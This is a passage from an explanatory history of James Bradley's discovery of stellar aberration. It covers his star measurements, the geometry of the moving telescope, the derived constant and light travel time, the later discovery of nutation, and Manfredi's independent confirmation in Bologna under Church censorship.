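More than 200 stars in Flamsteed's catalogue came within the telescope's range, and at least twelve were bright enough to follow all year, including by day. Bradley says he could have managed with a shorter arc, but he wanted to include Capella, the only first-magnitude star that passes so near the zenith there. The telescope still exists. The National Maritime Museum's *Zenith sector* records that Bradley, as Astronomer Royal, would not bring it to Greenwich until the Government paid him £45 for it.

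### Rules without a cause

The new stars soon showed that the Kew rule was a special case. Only stars near the solstitial colure were furthest north and south at the equinoxes. After a few months Bradley thought he had found a rule that covered all of them:

- a star moved south during the part of the year when it crossed the meridian by day, and north when it crossed by night;
- it was furthest north when it crossed at about six in the evening, and furthest south when it crossed at about six in the morning.

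Gamma Draconis follows the rule. It crosses the meridian at about noon in December, when it is moving south, and at about six in the evening in September, when it is furthest north. The rule also covers 35 Camelopardalis, even though the two stars move in opposite directions in the same month. That star crosses at about six in the evening in March, when it is furthest north.

Bradley later found that the six o'clock rule was only approximate. By the rule, Eta Ursae Majoris, the star at the end of the Great Bear's tail, should have been furthest south at the beginning of January 1728, when it crossed at six in the morning. Bradley's letter gives the date as about 17 January, when it crossed shortly before five. A star hardly moves near its extremes, so its position changed by less than an arcsecond in those sixteen days. Bradley could easily have missed such a small change in his first few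 months at Wanstead, and he admits that he could not then prove the rule wrong.

Bradley also looked for a rule governing how far each star moved. He found that the ranges of Gamma Draconis and 35 Camelopardalis were in proportion to the sines of their latitudes, which are their angles from the plane of the Earth's orbit. Gamma Draconis is at 75° and 35 Camelopardalis at 28°, and the sines are 0.966 and 0.471. So if Gamma Draconis moves 39″, 35 Camelopardalis should move 19″, as he observed.

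Other stars fit less well. The same proportion gives Eta Ursae Majoris a range of 33″, but Bradley measured 36″. For Alpha Cassiopeiae it gives 29″, and he measured 34″. He could not tell whether the differences were real or came from observational errors, so he decided to wait until he had a full year of measurements. Meanwhile he "laid aside all Thoughts" about the cause, hoping to find it more easily once he knew precisely what he had to explain.

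This restraint helped Bradley because, had he insisted on the sine rule, he would have looked for a cause that produced it exactly, and the true cause doesn't. When the year was complete, in the late summer of 1728, he compared all his observations and resumed his search for an explanation. He found it in the Earth's motion combined with the finite speed of light.

### How far to trust Bradley's account

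Most of this story comes from the letter Bradley wrote to Halley after he had worked out the cause of the star's motion. For about a century there was little to check it against. Bradley's observing books went to Oxford after his death and then disappeared among the papers of a later professor, Thomas Hornsby. In *James Bradley*, the preface to his edition, Rigaud says the rediscovered papers were in great disorder when he received them in the summer of 1829.

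Fisher, who published a biography of Bradley in 2023, has compared the letter with the manuscripts, including three drafts of the letter. He concludes that the published story is "a careful reconstruction" designed to improve Bradley's reputation. In his view, the programme began with several ideas contrary to Newton's physics: a parallax as large as Hooke's 30″, a yearly nutation of up to 40″, and a medium in space dense enough to distort the atmosphere. Bradley had good reason to play these down. His uncle had died in 1724 without a will, which left Bradley with no income except from his professorship. He also belonged to the circle of Newton, who had given him a specially bound copy of the *Principia*.

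The other records show that Bradley tidied the story. He leaves out Molyneux's approach to Newton and the egg-shaped atmosphere, and he places his only remark on refraction after the year at Wanstead, although the partners had discussed the idea in 1726. He also introduces the latitude rule among the Wanstead results. But Finnegan quotes a rough notebook in which Bradley wrote down a version of it between 26 November and 2 December 1726, about nine months before the Wanstead telescope existed, and found that it held for a third star, in Perseus.

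Bradley's motive is harder to establish. Scientists often rearrange their work so that readers can follow it, and if Bradley had been intent on protecting his reputation, he might have left out more. He says openly that he and Molyneux suspected the instrument and then nutation, and that he mistook the six o'clock rule for a general law. Fisher's case is strongest on what the letter omits about Newton, which embarrassment explains more naturally than brevity does.

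None of this casts doubt on the motion itself. Molyneux began his own description of the telescope and the observations in or soon after 1725, before anyone had an explanation to defend. Busch found the original readings from Kew and Wanstead remarkably consistent with one another.

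## How do a moving Earth and light of finite speed shift the stars?

Bradley reasoned that because the Earth moves round the Sun and light takes time to travel, a telescope must tilt slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion to catch a star's light. The star therefore appears shifted in that direction.

### A particle of light in a moving tube

Bradley imagined a tube so narrow that only one particle of light fits inside it. Suppose a star is directly overhead and its light comes straight down. If the tube is at rest, it must stand upright, or the particle will hit the side. Now suppose the upright tube moves steadily to the right. The particle enters at the top and falls straight down, but the tube keeps moving, so its left wall hits the particle.

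To let the particle through, the tube has to lean to the right, with its top ahead of its bottom. When the particle has fallen halfway, the tube's midpoint has reached the same spot, and when the particle has fallen all the way, the bottom of the tube and the observer's eye have arrived underneath it. The particle has travelled straight down, but the observer is looking along a leaning tube and sees the star to the right of its true place.

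In Bradley's diagram, the particle falls from C to A while the eye moves from B to A, so the ratio of CA to BA equals the ratio of the speed of light to the speed of the eye. The tube lies along the third side of the triangle, BC. The shift is the angle at C between the tube and the light's real path.

Light took about 25 billionths of a second to travel down the 24-foot telescope at Kew. In that time the Earth, moving at about 30 kilometres a second, carried the telescope about 0.7 mm, or 1/35 of an inch. The top of the tube had to lean ahead of the bottom by up to that distance, a little more than one turn of Graham's screw. The angle does not depend on the length of the tube. The Wanstead telescope was about half as long, so light took about half the time to travel down it and the Earth moved about half as far.

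If light arrived instantly, the tube would have no time to move and the star would appear in its true place, however fast the Earth was going. The star's apparent position also does not shift if the eye moves directly towards or away from it, because the tube then slides along its own length.

### How large the shift is

Bradley's rule covers light arriving at any slant. The sine of the shift is to the sine of the star's apparent inclination to the line of motion as the speed of the eye is to the speed of light. If α is the shift, θ the apparent angle between the star and the line of motion, v the speed of the eye and c the speed of light, then:

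sin α = (v/c) × sin θ

This is the law of sines, by which the sides of a triangle are proportional to the sines of the angles opposite them. Side BA, which represents v, is opposite the shift at C, and side CA, which represents c, is opposite the angle at B, where the tube meets the line of motion.

Bradley illustrated the rule by supposing that light moved only 1,000 times faster than the eye. A star at right angles to the motion would then appear about 3½′ from its true place, at an angle of 89°56½′ to the line of motion. If the eye reversed direction at the same speed, the star would appear 3½′ from its true place on the other side, a total change of 7′.

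Light is really about 10,000 times faster than the Earth, so the largest shift is about a tenth of the one in Bradley's example. Dividing the Earth's speed of 29.8 kilometres a second by light's speed of 299,792 gives 0.0000994 radians, or 20.5″, which is called the constant of aberration. A star at 30° to the line of motion shifts by half as much, because the sine of 30° is one half.

For a star overhead, Timberlake gives the formula tan α = v/c, which is the same rule applied to light arriving at right angles to the Earth's motion. Bradley treated light as particles, but derivations that treat it as waves or use relativity give an angle he could not have distinguished from his own.

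### Where falling rain helps

The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut compared aberration to rain in 1746, and writers have used the comparison ever since, though Bradley's letter does not mention rain. Explaining Science gives the example of people walking quickly through vertical rain, who have to tilt their umbrellas forward. The comparison makes it easier to remember which way the telescope leans and why it leans more if the observer moves faster.

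A walker can test whether the rain is really slanting by turning round and walking back at the same speed. If the slant reverses, the walking is causing it. In *On Light*, the Victorian astronomer John Herschel compared the walker's two directions to the Earth's motion at opposite sides of its orbit. The Earth reverses direction every six months, and the shift in the stars' positions reverses with it.

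The walker can stand still and see that the rain falls vertically, but an astronomer can't stop the Earth, and so never sees a star in its true place. Astronomers can see only changes in the shift. For example, the Sun carries the Earth round the Galaxy at more than 200 kilometres a second, which displaces some stars by over two arcminutes. Nobody notices this displacement, because the speed and direction of the motion hardly change in a lifetime.

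The Earth's daily rotation changes an observer's direction of motion, but even at the equator its speed is about 1/64 of the orbital speed. Bradley measured the declinations of stars as they crossed the meridian, and rotation has no effect on these because it carries the observer due east.

### The path of a star over a year

The Earth always moves at right angles to the line of sight to a star at the pole of the ecliptic, so the star's shift is always the full 20.5″. The direction of the shift turns with the Earth's direction of motion, so the star appears to trace a circle about 41″ across each year. Bradley's measurements gave a diameter between 40″ and 41″.

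A star in the plane of the Earth's orbit instead appears to move back and forth over the year along a line 41″ long. Explaining Science gives the example of a star opposite the Sun in June. In June the Earth is moving across the line of sight, so the star appears 20.5″ to one side of its true position. In September the Earth is moving directly away from the star, and there is no shift. In December the star appears 20.5″ to the other side, and in March, when the Earth is moving directly towards it, the shift is again zero.

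Any other star traces an ellipse. Bradley explained why in a demonstration of his rules that Rigaud printed in 1832. He pictured the star going round the same circle, in a plane parallel to the Earth's orbit. An observer sees this circle at an angle, so it looks flattened, like a coin lying on a table. The ellipse's long axis is still 41″, and its short axis is 41″ times the sine of the star's ecliptic latitude.

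In the letter to Halley, Bradley treated the Earth's orbit as a circle to keep the calculation simple. The Earth actually moves at 30.3 kilometres a second in January and 29.3 in July, so the largest shift varies between 20.8″ and 20.2″. Bradley showed in the demonstration that the path of a star at the pole of the ecliptic is still a circle, with the star's true place slightly off its centre. Explaining Science instead says the path is slightly elliptical. The offset from the centre is about a third of an arcsecond and stays the same all year, so it does not affect the motion an astronomer sees.

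### Why the shift comes three months after parallax

Parallax shifts a star towards the Sun's place in the sky, while aberration shifts it towards the point the Earth is heading for. The Earth's orbit is nearly a circle, so this point is always about 90° from the Sun, where the Sun was three months earlier. In March the Earth is heading for the place the Sun occupied in December, so aberration shifts a star in March the way parallax would have shifted it in December. The two effects produce ellipses of the same shape, but a star reaches each point on its aberration ellipse three months after the matching point on its parallax ellipse.

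The delay arises because velocity is the rate at which position changes. The Earth's velocity along any line across its orbit is zero when the Earth is at either end of the line and greatest when it is level with the middle. So when the parallax in a given direction is greatest, the aberration in that direction is zero, and three months later the parallax is zero and the aberration is greatest.

MathPages' *Stellar Aberration* makes the same point with calculus. Bradley was in effect expecting a sine and found a cosine, and because the cosine is the derivative of the sine, the result suggests an effect of velocity. This argument does not appear in Bradley's letter, and the timing alone could not have led him to the answer, because the egg-shaped atmosphere that he and Molyneux had considered would have produced the same timing.

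### Why distance makes no difference

The triangle for parallax has the star at one corner, so the angle shrinks as the star gets farther away. The triangle for aberration fits inside the telescope. Its sides are the distance the light travels down the tube and the distance the tube moves in that time, and neither depends on the star's distance. Two stars in the same direction therefore shift by the same amount if their light arrives at the same speed, even if one is a thousand times farther away. In the demonstration, Bradley called aberration "a kind of parallax" that comes from the relative velocity of light and the Earth and affects even stars too distant to show ordinary parallax.

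This is why aberration hid parallax from everyone who looked for it with a single star. For parallax to be as large as 20.5″, a star would have to be only about 10,000 times as far away as the Sun. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 27 times that distance away. The parallax Bessel eventually measured, for the star 61 Cygni, was about 65 times smaller than the largest shift from aberration. Because aberration doesn't depend on a star's distance, measuring it, however accurately, can't show how far away the star is.

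### The two stars at Kew

Aberration has to explain why Gamma Draconis and its control star, 35 Camelopardalis, moved in opposite directions, and why one moved twice as far as the other. Both stars are about 51½° north of the celestial equator, and the plane of the Earth's orbit is tilted to the equator by 23½°. Gamma Draconis lies on the side of the sky where that plane runs south of the equator, so its latitude, measured from the plane, is 51½° + 23½°, or 75°. 35 Camelopardalis lies on the opposite side, where the plane runs north of the equator, so its latitude is 51½° − 23½°, or 28°. According to MathPages, these are the highest and lowest latitudes a star that far north of the equator can have.

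In March the Earth is heading for the southernmost point of the ecliptic, where the Sun was in December. This point is due south of Gamma Draconis, so the star shifts south. The shortest path from 35 Camelopardalis to the same point runs north over the celestial pole, so that star shifts north. In September the Earth is heading for the opposite point, and both shifts reverse. In June and December it is heading at right angles to the north–south line through the two stars, and their declinations are close to their true values.

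The sizes follow from the sine rule. In March and September the line of the Earth's motion makes an angle of 75° with the direction of Gamma Draconis and 28° with that of 35 Camelopardalis. If the full circle is 40.4″ across, the declinations of the two stars should range over:

- **Gamma Draconis:** 40.4″ × sin 75° = 40.4″ × 0.966 = 39″
- **35 Camelopardalis:** 40.4″ × sin 28° = 40.4″ × 0.47 = 19″

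Bradley observed 39″ for Gamma Draconis and 19″ for the other star. Only the second result is a real test, because he had worked out the 40.4″ from the motion of Gamma Draconis itself. The choice of star hardly matters, because 40.4″ is also the average that *A Review on the Properties and Nature of Light* (2026) gives for Bradley's stars. The ratio between the two ranges, just over 2 to 1, doesn't depend on the speed of light.

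### The rule for other stars

The simple sine rule works for the two Kew stars because both lie near the solstitial colure, the circle that runs through the celestial pole and the pole of the ecliptic. The short axis of a star's ellipse always points towards the pole of the ecliptic, while declination changes in the direction of the celestial pole. For these stars the two directions are almost the same, so the length of the short axis is the range in declination. For a star elsewhere, the ellipse is tilted and extends farther north and south than the length of its short axis.

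Bradley's general rule allows for the tilt. It has three steps:

1. Find A, the angle at the star between the direction of the ecliptic pole and the direction of the celestial pole.
2. Find a second angle, B, from tan B = tan A ÷ sin(latitude).
3. Multiply the width of the full circle by sin A ÷ sin B to get the range in declination.

As A shrinks to zero, sin A ÷ sin B approaches the sine of the latitude, so the general rule turns into the simple one.

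This calculation works for Eta Ursae Majoris, which had not fitted the simple rule. In Bradley's time the star's latitude was about 54.4° and A was about 38.6°. Dividing tan A (0.798) by the sine of the latitude (0.813) gives 0.98, so B is about 44.5°. Sin A ÷ sin B is 0.624 ÷ 0.701, or 0.89, and the range is 40.4″ × 0.89, or 36″, as Bradley measured.

Aberration also explains the six o'clock rule that had misled Bradley at Wanstead. The point in the sky that the Earth is moving toward crosses the meridian at about six in the morning all year. A star that passes overhead at that time is north of this point, so it shifts south. When a star passes overhead at six in the evening, the point is on the far side of the celestial pole, so the star shifts north. The rule would be exact if the Earth's orbit lay in the plane of the equator, but the orbit is tilted, so most stars reach their extremes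 somewhat earlier or later.

The angle B gives the correct date for Eta Ursae Majoris to be furthest south. The star's true and apparent declinations are equal when the Sun is 44.5° past the star, measured along the ecliptic. The star is furthest south when the Sun has moved another 90°, to a longitude of about 307½°. In Bradley's calendar, the Sun reached that longitude on about 17 January 1728, the date he gives in his letter.

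## How well did the explanation fit the observations?

Bradley's explanation has only one unknown quantity, the ratio of the speed of light to the speed of the Earth, which sets the width of the circle traced by a star at the pole of the ecliptic. If the explanation is right, measurements of any star must give the same width for this circle.

### Eight stars, one circle

Bradley reported how far eight stars moved north and south, and worked out from each how wide the full circle would have to be.

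| Star | Furthest north | Range in declination | Full circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma Draconis | September | 39″ | 40.4″ |
| Beta Draconis | September | 39″ | 40.2″ |
| Eta Ursae Majoris | July | 36″ | 40.4″ |
| Alpha Cassiopeiae | Late December | 34″ | 40.8″ |
| Tau Persei | Late December | 25″ | 41″ |
| Alpha Persei | Early January | 23″ | 40.2″ |
| 35 Camelopardalis | March | 19″ | 40.2″ |
| Capella | February | 16″ | About 40″ |

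The largest range is more than twice the smallest, but the circles agree to within about 1″. The telescope was not quite accurate enough to ensure agreement this close, since an error of half an arcsecond in Capella's range would change its circle by 1¼″. Bradley trusted Capella less than the others because it passed farther from the zenith and showed small changes he could not explain. Tau Persei was too faint to see in late June, when it should have been farthest south, so he used its position on 29 July and calculated the rest of its range.

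Bradley settled on a circle of 40½″ and thought it could not be wrong by as much as 1″. The modern figure is 41.0″.

The stars Bradley used also ranged in brightness from Capella, of the first magnitude, to stars of the fifth or sixth. A sixth-magnitude star is about 100 times fainter than a first-magnitude one. Bradley thought it very likely that the stars therefore differed greatly in distance too. If light slowed down on a long journey, the more distant stars would have traced wider circles. Their circles were no wider, so he concluded that the light of all stars travels at the same speed, however far it has come. His measurements could show this only to within two or three per cent.

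### Through the year

The circles in the earlier table come almost entirely from each star's two extreme positions. To test the months in between, Bradley compared his observations of Gamma Draconis in 1727 and 1728 with the positions he expected. The table below gives some of his measurements of the star's distance south of its northernmost position. The last column gives the distance calculated from his rule for each date, using a full circle of 40½″ and rounded to the nearest half arcsecond.

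| Date (Julian calendar) | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1727 | 4½″ | 4½″ |
| 17 November | 11½″ | 12″ |
| 6 December | 17½″ | 18½″ |
| 24 January 1728 | 34″ | 34″ |
| 10 February | 38″ | 37″ |
| 7 March | 39″ | 39″ |
| 6 April | 36″ | 36½″ |
| 6 May | 28½″ | 29½″ |
| 5 June | 18½″ | 20″ |
| 3 July | 11½″ | 11½″ |
| 6 September | 0″ | 0″ |

On 6 December, for example, the Sun had moved about 87° along the ecliptic since the star was furthest north. Half the star's expected range is 19.56″, so the star should have been 19.56″ × (1 − cos 87°), or 18.5″, south of its northernmost position. Bradley found it 17½″ south. The largest difference between the predicted and observed positions in the table is 1½″, on 5 June.

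Bradley made more than 70 observations of Gamma Draconis in a year, and only one differed from the expected position by more than 2″. That one differed by less than 3″, and he had marked it as doubtful because of cloud. Of about 50 observations of Eta Ursae Majoris, only one differed by as much as 2″, and he had marked it as doubtful because the air was unsteady. He also attributed most of the smaller differences to the air, which made the stars "dance to and fro" on the wire.

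Bradley admitted that the agreement was much closer than he had expected, and that experienced observers might think it too close. His original readings suggest that it was not too close. Busch analysed them a century later and found a typical error of 0.76″ for Gamma Draconis and 0.91″ for Eta Ursae Majoris. With random errors of that size, about one observation in 110 of the first star and one in 35 of the second should be off by more than 2″. Bradley's figures of one in 70 and one in 50 are about what an honest observer would get.

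Bradley used the observations to set the width of the circle, each star's starting position, and its yearly drift from precession. He could not adjust the dates of the extremes or the shape of the curve between them, but these also matched the observations.

Eta Ursae Majoris was the harder test because precession carries it south by about 20″ a year, more than half the full range over which aberration shifts it. If this southward drift had been uneven, the star would have strayed from its expected path in some seasons, but it did not.

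### How long sunlight takes to reach the Earth

The width of the circle also gives the time that light takes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. Using the 40.4″ circle from Gamma Draconis, the calculation has three steps:

1. Half of 40.4″ is 20.2″, or 0.00009793 radians. This is the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, so light is about 10,210 times as fast as the Earth.
2. The Earth goes round its orbit in 365.25 days, or 31,557,600 seconds. Light would cover the same circle in 31,557,600 ÷ 10,210, or 3,091 seconds.
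3. The distance from the Sun to the Earth is the radius of that circle. Dividing 3,091 by 2π gives 492 seconds, or 8 minutes 12 seconds.

Bradley could calculate how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth without using the Sun's distance in miles, which astronomers in 1729 did not know accurately. From his final figure of 40½″, he got 8 minutes 13 seconds, which he thought was probably right to within 5 or 10 seconds. The modern value is 8 minutes 19 seconds, a difference of 6 seconds.

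Astronomers had already used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons to estimate how long light takes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. Rømer's estimate was 11 minutes, and later observers had reduced it to about 7. Bradley's result fell between them. Both methods depended on the finite speed of light but had almost nothing else in common. Rømer had timed eclipses with a clock and Bradley had measured angles with a micrometer screw, so an error in one method would not have produced a matching error in the other. If the stars had appeared to move for some unrelated reason, such as distortion by the atmosphere, the same calculation could have given one minute or one hour.

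The agreement was still fairly loose, because travel times estimated from the eclipses ranged from 7 to 11 minutes. Those times correspond to circles about 34½″ and 54″ wide, so any circle between those widths would have agreed with the eclipses. The eclipses could confirm that the speed from Bradley's explanation was roughly right, but they could not check his figure to within a few seconds. He wrote that eclipses could never reach the same exactness.

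Bradley also inferred that reflection does not change the speed of light. Jupiter's moons shine by reflected sunlight and the stars by their own light, yet the moons' eclipses and stellar aberration gave roughly the same speed. The eclipse estimates were too rough to rule out a moderate change.

### A limit on parallax

Bradley could now subtract aberration from his measurements and look for parallax in the remainder. A noticeable parallax would have put Gamma Draconis farther south in December and farther north in June than expected from aberration alone.

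In the table above, Gamma Draconis is about 1″ north of its expected position on 6 December and about 1½″ north on 5 June, whereas parallax would have produced errors in opposite directions. Over all his observations, Bradley found that the star fitted his rule nearly as well in one season as in the other. He was confident that the parallax of Gamma Draconis and Eta Ursae Majoris was below 2″, and believed he would have noticed even 1″, especially in Gamma Draconis.

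He concluded from this that Gamma Draconis is more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun. The figure makes sense only if his 1″ is the total shift across the Earth's orbit, which is two Sun–Earth distances wide. A star that shifts by 1″ is 206,265 times as far away as the width of the baseline, or 412,530 Sun–Earth distances in this case. The modern definition of parallax uses a baseline of one Sun–Earth distance, so a parallax below 1″ would guarantee only half that distance.

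A limit of 1″ was enough to rule out Hooke's parallax of 27 or 30″ for Gamma Draconis. The true parallax was far too small for Bradley to measure. Modern measurements put it at 0.021″, about a thousandth of the star's largest shift from aberration, so the star is nearly 10 million times as far away as the Sun. Its total yearly shift from parallax, 0.042″, is about 1/24 of one division on Bradley's screw.

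### Why better arithmetic did not correct the constant

After Rigaud printed the original observations in 1832, the Royal Society of Sciences in Copenhagen offered a prize for a full analysis. By then astronomers had the method of least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Busch could therefore use about 1,950 of the Wanstead observations, covering 23 stars and 20 years, instead of relying mainly on each star's extreme positions.

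When Busch first gave every observation equal weight, the constant of aberration (half the width of the full circle) was 20.14″ from the Wanstead observations and 20.25″ from those at Kew. But the errors grew with a star's distance from the zenith, from 0.76″ for Gamma Draconis to 1.38″ for Capella, which supports Bradley's doubts about Capella. Busch therefore repeated the calculation with more weight on stars that passed nearly overhead. This raised the constant to 20.21″, with a probable error that he estimated at about 0.04″.

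The modern value is 20.4955″, so Busch's result was too small by about seven times his probable error. His sophisticated analysis came no closer than Bradley's 20.25″ of 1729. Bradley's second attempt was less accurate than his first: in 1748 he re-examined his best observations and reduced the circle's diameter to 40″, which makes the constant 20.0″.

Averaging many observations reduces random errors but does not remove errors that recur in the same season each year. The effects of heat and cold on an instrument repeat yearly, as aberration does. Krisciunas (1990), in *Pulkovo Observatory's Status in 19th Century Positional Astronomy*, quotes the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who wrote in 1895 that aberration was the constant most likely to be affected by systematic errors.

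Bradley's records do not rule out such effects. Busch noted that Bradley gave no thermometer or barometer readings, which are needed to correct for changes in refraction. The telescope also passed through two rooms that were seldom at the same temperature, so its tube and its graduated arc would have expanded by different amounts. These errors may not explain the whole shortfall, but further calculation cannot remove them. Later observers measured aberration more accurately with new instruments. From ten results obtained at the Pulkovo Observatory in Russia, Newcomb derived a constant of 20.493″.

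### The discrepancies that remained

Bradley's first year of observations at Wanstead also showed a small discrepancy that aberration could not explain. Astronomers then took precession to be 50″ a year, from which they could calculate how much each star's declination should change. Stars near the equinoctial colure, the circle through the celestial poles and the two equinox points, were changing by 1½″ or 2″ a year more than predicted. Some stars near the solstitial colure were changing by less than predicted.

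A different rate of precession would not solve the problem, because a faster rate would suit the first group but make the second fit worse. In the 1729 letter, Bradley said he could not yet tell whether the cause was something regular or a change in his instrument. He allowed for the discrepancy by using each star's observed yearly drift instead of the calculated one.

Bradley first suspected the plumb line, because its wire had broken three or four times that year and a new wire might hang slightly differently. *A Letter to the Right Honourable George Earl of Macclesfield* describes how he set the telescope by one wire, then by another, and compared the settings. He repeated this three or four times, and the settings always agreed to within half an arcsecond, so he decided to keep observing.

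By 1732 the discrepancies had grown to 9″ or 10″, too large to be telescope error. Bradley again compared Gamma Draconis with 35 Camelopardalis. At Kew, he and Molyneux had ruled out nutation, a nodding of the Earth's axis, because the two stars had moved by unequal amounts. This time, Gamma Draconis had moved north by as much as 35 Camelopardalis had moved south. Other pairs of stars on opposite sides of the pole behaved the same way, as expected if the axis was nodding.

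Whewell explained why Bradley could reject nutation and later discover it. This nodding of the Earth's axis takes about eighteen years, so it hardly changes a star's apparent position in one year but becomes noticeable over several.

Bradley suspected that the Moon caused the remaining discrepancies. In Newton's theory, precession occurs because the Sun and Moon pull on the Earth's equatorial bulge. The Moon's orbit is tilted to the Earth's, and the direction of the tilt turns through a full circle in 18 years and 7 months. During that time, the angle between the Moon's orbit and the Earth's equator changes by more than ten degrees, and the Moon's pull on the bulge changes with it. This angle was near its greatest when Bradley's telescope went up in 1727, and it reached its smallest value in 1736.

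By 1736, precession alone should have carried Gamma Draconis 8″ south of its 1727 position, but the star was 10″ north of that position, a difference of 18″. To explain this, the steady decrease in the tilt of the Earth's axis that several astronomers believed in would have had to reach an arcminute in thirty years, far more than older observations allowed. If the Moon was the cause, the stars should reverse direction and return to their places by about 1745.

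Bradley had moved to Oxford in 1732, but he left the telescope at Wanstead so that nothing would disturb its position. He went back around the beginning of September in most years to observe Gamma Draconis, and missed only 1744, when it was cloudy. The stars did turn back. The table shows four measurements from Bradley's second letter, in arcseconds south of a fixed mark on the telescope's arc, with the correction for each known cause.

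| Date | Measured | Precession | Aberration | Nutation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 1727 | 70.5 | −0.4 | +19.2 | −8.9 | 80.4 |
| 18 March 1728 | 108.7 | −0.8 | −19.0 | −8.6 | 80.3 |
| 9 September 1736 | 59.3 | −8.0 | +19.3 | +9.0 | 79.6 |
| 3 September 1745 | 86.3 | −15.4 | +19.2 | −8.9 | 81.2 |

The measured positions differed by up to 49″, but the corrected ones by only 1.6″. Bradley compared more than 300 observations of the star with his two explanations. Only eleven differed from the average by as much as 2″, and none by as much as 3″.

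The method depended on the telescope's line of sight staying fixed relative to its arc for 20 years. Bradley argued that it had stayed fixed, because the stars returned to their expected places at the end of the cycle. Busch later looked for changes between four periods of the observations and found none larger than half an arcsecond.

To calculate the nutation, Bradley supposed that the celestial pole moves round a circle 18″ across. John Machin, secretary of the Royal Society, had worked out from the theory of gravity how the motion should vary with the position of the Moon's orbit. His figures were too large, as he had expected, but they rose and fell with Bradley's observations. Bradley's circle gives 9″ for the constant of nutation, which is half the change in the axis's tilt. According to Krisciunas, the modern value is 9.2025″.

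Nutation did not account for everything either. In 1740 and 1741 Eta Ursae Majoris was 3″ farther from the pole than in other years. Eight observations within a week of 3 June 1740 agreed with one another, so Bradley did not think the difference was an observing error. He found that the observations fit somewhat better if the pole moved in an ellipse 18″ by 16″ rather than a circle, and suspected that the changing direction of the Moon's closest approach might also have an effect. His later observations had too many gaps to settle the question, and he left the exact shape of the pole's path for mathematicians to work out.

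## Who accepted the explanation, and what did opponents still say?

Bradley ended his 1729 letter by listing the objections still open to the "Anti-Copernicans", his name for those who believed that the Earth stands still. He had found no parallax, so they could go on citing its absence as evidence against the Earth's motion, as Tycho had. They could also reject his explanation of the stars' newly discovered motion by denying that the Earth moves and that light takes time to travel.

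The explanation needs both of these assumptions, so an opponent could reject it by denying either one, but would then have to find another cause for the stars' yearly shifts. Bradley made this point more aggressively in a later version of the letter that he never published, where he challenged the anti-Copernicans to explain the shifts with a stationary Earth.

Bradley also wrote that the close fit between his rule and his observations was "a kind of Demonstration" that the rule correctly described how the stars moved, whether or not he had found the real reason. Readers could therefore doubt the cause but trust the measurements. Manfredi, the Bologna astronomer who reviewed the earlier searches for parallax, took almost exactly this position in print.

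### The book that named the aberrations

Manfredi ran the observatory of Bologna's Institute of Sciences. Bologna belonged to the Papal States, and since 1616 the Catholic Church had banned books that taught the Earth's motion as fact. According to the Museo della Specola, Manfredi began looking for yearly shifts in 1707, after Maraldi sent him the Paris timings of Sirius and Arcturus, but the observatory he was using closed before he had enough observations.

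Manfredi then worked out in detail what parallax should look like, using a method that Gualandi and Bònoli describe in *Eustachio Manfredi e la prima conferma osservativa della teoria dell'aberrazione annua*. For a star at a given latitude, he drew the small ellipse that parallax would make it trace in a year. On different dates, he measured the time between two stars' crossings of the meridian. He converted the changes in this interval into angles and compared them with the stars' positions on the ellipses.

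The best observations did not fit parallax. Manfredi called the unexplained shifts in the stars' positions "aberrations" in his book *De annuis inerrantium stellarum aberrationibus* (1729), and concluded that astronomers should look for some other cause. Bradley later adopted the word for the motion he had discovered.

Manfredi finished the manuscript in March 1729, before reading Bradley's letter. His conclusion did not help the Copernicans, but his geometry assumed a moving Earth, and the censors objected. His friend Antonio Leprotti, the pope's physician, tried to speed up the book's approval in Rome and told Manfredi which phrases he had to change. In April, Leprotti asked whether anyone could have worse luck than to get this reviewer. In May, he wrote about not giving the Copernicans the weapons to prove their system.

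The book received its licence on 30 May. The changes may have been small, because the Museo della Specola reports only one likely correction in the manuscript, the phrase "Copernici sectatores" (followers of Copernicus), which Manfredi presumably added to attribute the idea of a moving Earth to others. He dedicated the book to Cardinal Giovanni Antonio Davia, who had given the observatory a large model of the Copernican system three years earlier.

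### A test from east to west

Bradley had measured only declinations. If his explanation was right, the stars must also move east and west by amounts that anyone could calculate. His letter left this motion out because he had no measurements of it.

From October 1728 to October 1729, Manfredi and his assistants timed stars as they crossed the meridian. The interval between two stars' crossings gives the difference in their right ascensions, the east–west coordinate on the sky. Gualandi and Bònoli count 91 pairs of stars. Two of Manfredi's sisters were among his assistants, according to *Manfredi, Eustachio* (2007) in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers.

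The sky turns through 15″ per second, so aberration, which shifts a star by up to 20.5″, can make a star near the celestial equator cross the meridian up to about 1.4 seconds early or late. When one star is late, a star on the opposite side of the sky is early, so the interval between their crossings can vary by about 5½ seconds over the year. Manfredi's wall-mounted semicircle, about three metres across, and his English pendulum clock were together accurate to about half a second, enough to detect the change.

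Manfredi's timings agreed with Bradley's rule. They were a strong check because he measured a different coordinate with different instruments, so an error in Graham's telescope or its plumb line could not have affected them. A translation of Bradley's letter reached Bologna only in September 1729, when the observations were nearly complete. The Museo della Specola suspects that Manfredi already knew of the discovery when he enlarged the programme in October 1728. He can't have known much, since Bradley had only just found the explanation.

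Manfredi published the results in 1731, and nobody else published a confirmation for years. He spent much of the paper refuting Peter Horrebow, Rømer's successor in Copenhagen, who had announced a parallax for Sirius and Vega in the book *Copernicus Triumphans*. The refutation helped with the censors; Leprotti wrote in November 1730 that finding Horrebow's observations inconclusive would "greatly help in lifting suspicions".

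In the paper, Manfredi accepted Bradley's law but not the Earth's motion. Leprotti had passed on advice from Rome not to support the Earth's motion too openly and, if possible, to refute it. Manfredi tried to refute it at the end of the paper, with an argument that Gualandi and Bònoli call decidedly contorted.

### Did Manfredi mean it?

Gualandi and Bonoli (2009), in *The search for stellar parallax and the discovery of the aberration*, leave open whether Manfredi really thought Bradley's hypothesis rash or only had to say so. The best evidence for censorship is a letter to Leprotti, cited by the Museo della Specola, in which Manfredi said he had treated the Earth's motion as a hypothesis only because the censors required it.

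Other Italian astronomers wrote similar disclaimers. Heilbron's *Science in the Shadow of the Vatican* describes one by Francesco Bianchini, who worked in Rome under several popes. His 1728 study of Venus placed the Earth in orbit round the Sun, but he said he had used the forbidden system only for convenience, because Tycho's would have made the diagrams 75 per cent larger. The censors praised this excuse. In private, Bianchini promoted Newton's *Principia* and searched for parallax.

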